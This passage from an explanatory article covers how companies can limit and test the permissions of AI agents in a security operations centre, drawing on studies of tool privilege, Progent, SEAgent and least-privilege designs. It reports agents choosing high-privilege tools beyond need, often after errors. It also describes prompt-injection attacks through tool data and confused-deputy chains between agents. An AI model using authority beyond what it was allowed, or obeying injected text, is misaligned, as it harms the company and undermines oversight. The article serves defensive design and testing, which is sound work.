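The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. Canale's simulated company had 200 employees and about 49 attacks a day, far more attacks than a real company of that size would face. If attacks were 100 times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the model would take 0.14 right actions a day and still two wrong ones. The chance that an action is right would fall from 87.5% to about 6.5%. In the laptop example, the two sides would then be 0.65 and 3.7, and the model should wait.

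Reviewers make mistakes too. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of response agents on 794 cases, reports that an agent correctly dismissed 73.4% of false alarms and that human analysts usually dismiss 70% to 80%. If analysts rejected a model's wrong proposals at that rate, they would stop about 1.5 of the two wrong actions a day in Canale's simulation. They might do worse, because each proposal comes with an explanation supporting it.

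Approval can also come too late. In an attack that Microsoft described in 2023, the intruders tried to encrypt a company's machines about half an hour after becoming active. The median human review in Canale's simulation took about as long, so an analyst might well have approved a response too late. Defender had already restricted the stolen account, which protected the machines that Defender covered. The intruders tried again later that day with other accounts, and Defender restricted those as well.

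A company can often combine a fast response with approval by splitting the action in two. The model isolates the laptop for 15 minutes immediately, and an analyst decides whether to extend the isolation. In the laptop example, a wrong isolation would then last 15 minutes instead of four hours, and acting at once would be worthwhile even if only about one isolation in 40 were right. This requires an analyst to be available within those 15 minutes, even at midnight. The enforcement layer also has to stop the model from renewing the isolation by itself, or a series of short isolations could last all night.

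## Who should set and enforce the limits, and how can they be tested?

The company that deploys a model should set its limits, and code outside the model should enforce them. Instructions and training can make a model use excessive authority less often, but they can't rule it out. The outside code can prevent it only to the extent that its rules are correct, so the company has to test the rules as well as the model.

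### How often agents choose more power than they need

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured how agents choose between tools when nobody restricts their choice. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with a task and six tools, any one of which could complete it. Three tools worked with ordinary permissions, and the other three had wider permissions or skipped a safeguard. For example, an agent asked to enrol a student in a biology course could go through the university's advising system or write directly to its database.

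The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, and the second succeeded. The high-privilege tools worked on the first call. An agent had five turns, and the researchers counted its behaviour as over-privileged if it used a high-privilege tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was the worst at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 stayed below 10%.

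These rates include what the agents did after the errors, and many models picked high-privilege tools more often after an error than as their first choice. GPT-5.2 picked a high-privilege tool first in five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. SOC tools also time out, so an agent whose search of one mailbox fails might try a tool that searches everyone's.

Limits were easier to enforce in the scenarios than they would be in real work, because an ordinary tool was always sufficient. In a SOC, a failed search may mean that the tool can't do the job, and asking for more access may then be right. The scenarios also had no attacker, so the rates describe ordinary errors and not how a model behaves when someone tries to mislead it.

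### What training changes

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably teach it to use less authority. Yang and colleagues applied AgentAlign, an existing safety-training method, to two small models. One model's harm score on a separate test of harmful requests fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its over-privileged rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model's harm score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, while its over-privileged rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

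Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers showed models examples of careful tool choice, then had them practise with a reward of 1 point for finishing with ordinary tools only, 0.3 for using a high-privilege tool after trying all the ordinary ones, and −1 for using one earlier. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, while its scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics barely fell.

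That is a large improvement, but 27% is still far too high for a model that can disable accounts. Ordinary tools also failed once and then worked in both the practice tasks and the test, so the model may partly have learned that a second try succeeds, which isn't always true of real tools.

### What instructions and labels change

A company that can't retrain a model can still tell it to prefer the least powerful tool, or show it how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested both methods with eight models on the same 544 scenarios in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). For the first, they instructed the models to use the minimum permissions and, after a failure, to retry at the same level of privilege first. For the second, they ended each tool's description with a label giving its class (read, write or administer)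 and a privilege score from 1 to 10.

The table shows five of the models. "Early use" is the over-privileged rate from the first study, and "safe completion" means the agent finished the task without using any high-privilege tool.

| Model | Early use, no help | Early use, both | Safe completion, no help | Safe completion, labels | Safe completion, instruction | Safe completion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
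| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Labels alone cut early use of high-privilege tools by half or more on several models, but they mostly delayed the switch to those tools and hardly changed how many tasks ended safely. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels or the instruction, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a high-privilege tool. With labels alone, it tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each and then switched to the same high-privilege tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

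The content of the label mattered. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced it with each tool's typical response time, early use did not fall meaningfully on any model, and on DeepSeek-v3.2 it rose from 18.6% to 30.7%. Labels with 30% of their costs set at random still worked nearly as well on the two models tested. A company's labels therefore don't have to be perfect, but an attacker who could edit them could probably steer the agent.

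Claude's rate of safe completion was low because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. An analyst could take over from there, so this might be the best behaviour in the table for a SOC.

The rates depend heavily on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had an early-use rate of 55.9% in the first study and 12.9% in the second, where it often called tools that didn't exist. Both studies used models that are less capable than the best available at the end of 2026.

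Even with both kinds of help, Qwen3.5-397B used a high-privilege tool at least once in 39% of scenarios. If its operator had withheld the three high-privilege tools, the rate would have been zero, and the model could still have completed every task.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends combining the model's own restraint, as a first filter, with an external check that makes the final decision. The filter reduces the number of requests that the check refuses or sends to a person, but it can't replace the check, partly because a model's restraint leaves no record of a policy decision for an auditor to examine.

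### Rules on tools and arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe an enforcement layer that sits between an agent and its tools. Its policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the arguments, which are the values the agent passes to the tool. An agent investigating the Administrator's midnight login might have these rules:

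- allow a search of login records if the account is "Administrator" and the period is 24 hours or less
- allow isolation of a machine if it is the one named in the alert and the isolation lasts 15 minutes or less
- forbid isolation of any machine on the list of login servers

When the agent requests a tool, Progent checks the request against the rules for that tool, without using a model. It checks the "forbid" rules first. If none applies, it looks for an "allow" rule whose conditions the request meets. If it finds none, it refuses the request and returns an error with the reason, so the agent can try something else.

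The same strictness also prevents useful work. Under these rules, Progent would block a search of the Administrator's logins over the past week, even if the intruder had first appeared on Tuesday.

Few companies could write new rules by hand for every alert. In Progent, a language model drafts them from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside data. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes, and by then an attacker may have influenced what it reads. Progent therefore passes each change to an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values could satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a request that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not. With A(P) as the set of requests that policy P allows, a change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only if

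A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval. Shortening the search period from 24 hours to one hour passes automatically. Replacing permission to isolate one machine with permission to isolate a different one needs approval, even though the number of machines stays the same.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data that tools return. Without Progent, attackers succeeded 39.9% of the time on AgentDojo, and with it they succeeded 1.0% of the time. On a second test set, ASB, their success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, so the model that drafted the rules had allowed them.

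The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, though some models completed slightly fewer. However, many of the tasks had a clear goal from the start. Rules that the model wrote at the beginning and never changed were enough to cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. The first request in a SOC investigation is a much weaker guide to what the agent will need.

The main results also came from a setting in which Progent approved every rule change automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore had no effect on these results. The protection came from the rules and the judgement of the model that wrote them. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every change that loosened them, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only about 6% of changes needed this review.

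*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. The objection is fair and applies to any enforcement layer. Even with perfect rules, an attacker can persuade the agent to take a permitted action for a bad reason, such as isolating the machine in the alert when nothing is wrong with it. The attacker can also corrupt the agent's written summary, because Progent checks only tool calls. A company can reduce this second problem by making "close this alert" a tool call, so that the rules cover it.

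### Rules on where information came from

Some sequences of actions are harmful even though each action is harmless alone. An agent may need to read staff records for one task and send email for another, but it should not read the records and then email them to a stranger.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, an enforcement layer that checks the path information takes as well as each individual call. SEAgent draws a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved in a task and adds an arrow whenever information passes from one to another. Each tool has labels for whether it acts on something local, external or physical; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the action is; whether its output is trustworthy; and whether that output is personal.

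One rule blocks an agent from using a tool that changes something of moderate or high sensitivity once information from an external, unfiltered source has reached the agent. The rule applies even if several other steps or agents lie between the source and the tool call.

In tests by Ji and colleagues, SEAgent reduced the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo test set from 39.1% to zero. It also stopped every attack in a second test set, InjecAgent, including attacks through poisoned reference documents that had succeeded up to 80% of the time against an unprotected agent.

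The agent lost little function in one test and more in another. On tasks from API-Bank, a collection of everyday requests, its accuracy rose slightly when a task needed one tool or at least three, and fell from 79% to 71% when it needed two. When the test also used SEAgent's memory system, average accuracy fell from 73% to 68%, and accuracy on two-tool tasks fell from 74% to 50%.

SEAgent wrongly refused two tasks, about 5% of those with three or more tools, and none of the others. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would prevent these refusals, but it would also let attackers get text past the rule, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

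A SOC would face the same choice with its own logs, and much more often, because almost every investigation starts with records that an outsider helped to write. If the company labels those records as external and unfiltered, SEAgent will never let an agent that has read them isolate a machine. Labeling them as local or trusted means the rule gives no protection against false telemetry. SEAgent can ask a person instead of refusing, which is probably the best setting for a SOC, but someone then has to approve almost every response.

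When no rule covers a request, SEAgent allows it, while Progent refuses it, following the 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults.

### Five levels of permission

Surapani and colleagues list five levels at which a company can limit an agent:

| Level | What the company decides | Example for the midnight login |
|---|---|---|
| Tools visible | Which tools the agent knows about | Log search and isolation, but no tool for deleting accounts |
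| Call | Whether the current step needs the tool | No isolation before the agent has checked a trusted record |
| Argument | Which targets, recipients or amounts the agent may name | Only the machine in the alert |
| Data returned | How much of the tool's output reaches the agent | Account, hour, machine and outcome, but no typed web addresses |
| Delegation | What a helper agent inherits | A helper that summarises logs can't isolate anything |

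*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool an agent can see as part of its standing authority, because the agent could use any of them at any moment. Hiding unneeded tools is the easiest limit to set, and a closed list of actions works mainly by limiting which tools the agent can see.

Hiding tools is too coarse to be the only limit. The Progent experiments included a defence in which a model chose the tools needed before each task and the rest were removed. It stopped fewer attacks than Progent and caused more legitimate tasks to fail, because it could only remove a tool or leave it fully open. An agent that has to isolate one laptop needs the isolation tool, but without a limit on the tool's arguments, it could also isolate the login servers.

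According to Surapani and colleagues, the permission systems of the large cloud providers can already limit which categories of tool an agent may call, but the agent's credentials don't show which task justifies a call or who asked for it. A company that uses only these systems would have to build its own checks on purpose and context.

### Who writes the rules?

The people who would suffer from a wrong action should have a say in the limits. The team that runs the login servers knows what depends on them, and the SOC knows which responses can't wait. Neither group can write rules for every alert, so the limits should be set in layers.

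Progent supports this with general rules that stay fixed while the rules for each task change. A task's rules can't allow anything the general rules forbid. Several groups can add general rules in order of priority. In a SOC, the head of security could forbid any automatic action on login servers, the SOC manager could then cap isolations at 50 a day, and a model could draft the rules for a single alert within those limits. A mistake by the model would matter less because the model couldn't remove the cap.

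Existing guidance offers principles more than ready-made rules. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite industry guidance that recommends giving each agent its own identity and a specific scope instead of letting it borrow an employee's account. They add that this is often hard because one agent may handle many kinds of task. Surapani and colleagues describe a draft specification, AI Agent Authentication and Authorization, that treats an agent as software with delegated authority and emphasises keeping the user's identity available for checks and audits.

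### When the task changes

Suppose the agent finds that the midnight visitor also logged in to a second machine. It now needs records its first rules didn't cover. As with staged access to data, waiting for an analyst to approve each request would slow the investigation, but granting every request would let an attacker widen the agent's access.

Asking a person for approval each time may not help much. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests were surely reasonable, but people who almost always click "yes" are unlikely to notice a request they should refuse. Progent can use a fixed rule to approve some expansions of an agent's access. A company could therefore let the agent read basic login records for any machine that the firewall has linked to the first one, and leave the analyst to review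 new actions.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a more flexible system. An agent starts with a small amount of authority and can borrow more for a limited time, up to a maximum set by its owner. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills gradually. More powerful permissions cost more, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The price also rises as the agent approaches a combination of permissions that the company has forbidden:

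multiplier = 1 / (1 − share of the forbidden combination already reached)

One combination the proposal forbids is reading untrusted input, reading sensitive data, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside. An agent with one of these abilities uses its budget at 1.5 times the normal rate, and an agent with two uses it at three times the normal rate. The system refuses the third ability whatever the budget.

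An agent can't get around the rule by giving up a permission. If it has read an attacker's text in the log, that text stays in its working memory after its access to the log ends, so the system still counts the permission until the session ends.

The proposal has no experimental results yet. In a SOC, it would also forbid the most obvious design for a response agent, because that agent would combine all three parts by reading logs that attackers can write to, reading records about employees, and isolating machines. The company could replace employees' details with neutral labels before the agent sees them, or have a second agent isolate the machines.

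### Safe permissions can combine into unsafe ones

Dividing the work between two agents helps only if the second agent doesn't simply do what the first one tells it. Suppose a triage agent reads logs and writes tickets, and a response agent reads tickets and isolates machines. The triage agent can't isolate machines, and the response agent never reads an attacker's log entry. But if the triage agent copies a false story into a ticket, the response agent may act on it. The response agent would be a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare. Ji and colleagues showed that in several existing systems, an untrusted agent could use a trusted one this way. SEAgent's rules can follow information from one agent to the next, and they blocked the example the researchers traced. But the researchers switched the rules off when they measured how well teams of agents worked, so they didn't measure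 how much legitimate cooperation the rules would block.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to search for such combinations before any agent runs. The method counts one agent as connected to another if the first can write to something the second can read, or if the two can send each other messages. It draws an arrow from the first to the second if the connection scores above a threshold that the company chooses.

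The score measures how far apart in the company the agents' permissions lie. Parisel arranges all resources in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, departments at depth 1, and so on. For two resources whose smallest shared unit is at depth D, the distance is

F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where F is between 1 and 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the resources. The connection's score is the largest distance between any of the relevant permissions of the two agents. If F is 1.5, a pair of resources in two different departments has a distance of 1.5 × 1/2 = 0.75, and a pair within one department has a distance of 1.5 × 1/8, or about 0.19.

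With a threshold of 0.5, the method would flag a triage agent in security whose tickets influence an agent that can read finance records. It would miss the triage and response agents above if all their permissions lay within the security department, because even the highest value of F gives only 0.25. Parisel says the distance doesn't measure how severe an action is. A SOC would therefore need a lower threshold, or a separate list of dangerous actions to trace back through the graph. The method can also flag connections that no data ever crosses, and Parisel doesn't measure how often either error would happen.

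Surapani and colleagues point out that even a single agent may infer something private by combining sources that are each harmless. For instance, an agent with access to door records, login times and calendars might infer that an employee is ill. The researchers consider limits on such combinations one of the main unsolved problems, because checking each request separately would give no grounds for refusing any of them.

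### A test for a SOC assistant

A company can find out what its limits cost by running the same assistant on the same cases with wide and narrow permissions. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of least privilege should measure wrong refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. A SOC can do this with its own records:

1. Collect past incidents, such as 60 from the last two years, and add some red-team attacks. Past incidents include only attacks that somebody noticed, so they make any system look better than it is.
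2. Collect ordinary days as well, such as 30, including days with software updates, staff travel and urgent repairs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's 2025 warning about response platforms that cut off legitimate users applies most to days like these.
3. Replace the real tools with copies that return the old records and write down each requested action without carrying it out. Make some calls fail temporarily, since failures prompted much of the excessive tool use in the 544 scenarios.
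4. Run every case with wide permissions, with wide permissions plus an instruction to use as little authority as possible, and with narrow permissions that an enforcement layer applies. Repeat each run several times, because a model's choices vary.
5. Repeat the incidents with false explanations in the fields that outsiders can write to. Fit each explanation to its incident, as Pasquini and colleagues did.

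Analysts who don't know which permissions applied should then judge whether each refused action was legitimate, because the people who designed the narrow rules may be too quick to call a refusal correct.

The company can trust replay results only up to the assistant's first containment action. Once the assistant isolates a machine, a real intruder would have changed plans, so the old records no longer show what would have happened next. To test what happens after that point, the company needs a simulated network with a live red team.

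An engineer should test the largest possible harm separately, without the model. The engineer should assume that the attacker controls every request, and work out the worst sequence that the enforcement layer would allow. If the wide permissions let the assistant isolate all 10,000 machines, and staff would need 24 hours to reconnect them, the largest harm is 240,000 machine-hours of isolation. If the narrow permissions allow 50 isolations a day of at most four hours each, without renewals, it is 200 machine-hours a day. The engineer should also count the records that the assistant could read and send out, and the alerts it could close. A solver like Progent's could check whether any permitted request touches a login server.

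The results might look like these invented figures:

| Measure | Wide permissions | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks, of 60 | 9 | 12 |
| Legitimate actions refused per ordinary day | 0 | 4 |
| Median time from alert to containment | 1 minute | 6 minutes |
| Largest harm from a fully misled model in a day | 240,000 machine-hours | 200 machine-hours |

Sixty incidents are too few to establish the difference in missed attacks, although it looks worrying. Suppose the assistant missed seven attacks under both settings, another two only with wide permissions, and another five only with narrow ones. The comparison then depends on the seven attacks missed under just one setting. If the settings were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to two would still happen about 45% of the time. The company would need more incidents, or it could read the five cases missed only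 with narrow permissions to see whether the limits caused the misses.

Reading the cases is more useful than counting them because it shows which limit to change. If three of the five attacks depended on a login record from the previous week, extending the search period might let the assistant catch those attacks without giving it any new power over machines. If most of the refused actions came from one repair team, a narrow exception for that team's machines might be enough. The company should then test the revised rules on incidents it hasn't used before, since rules adjusted to fit the 60 cases will do well on them.

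The median does not show how long individual delays were, so the company should also compare each delay with how quickly that attack spread, and record how long requests waited for an analyst at night.

A company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the tools or the rules. A new model may use a permission that the old one did not, and a new tool may connect two agents that could not influence each other before. The company needs to recalculate the largest possible harm only when the tools, the rules or the network change, because that calculation already assumes the worst possible behavior from the model.
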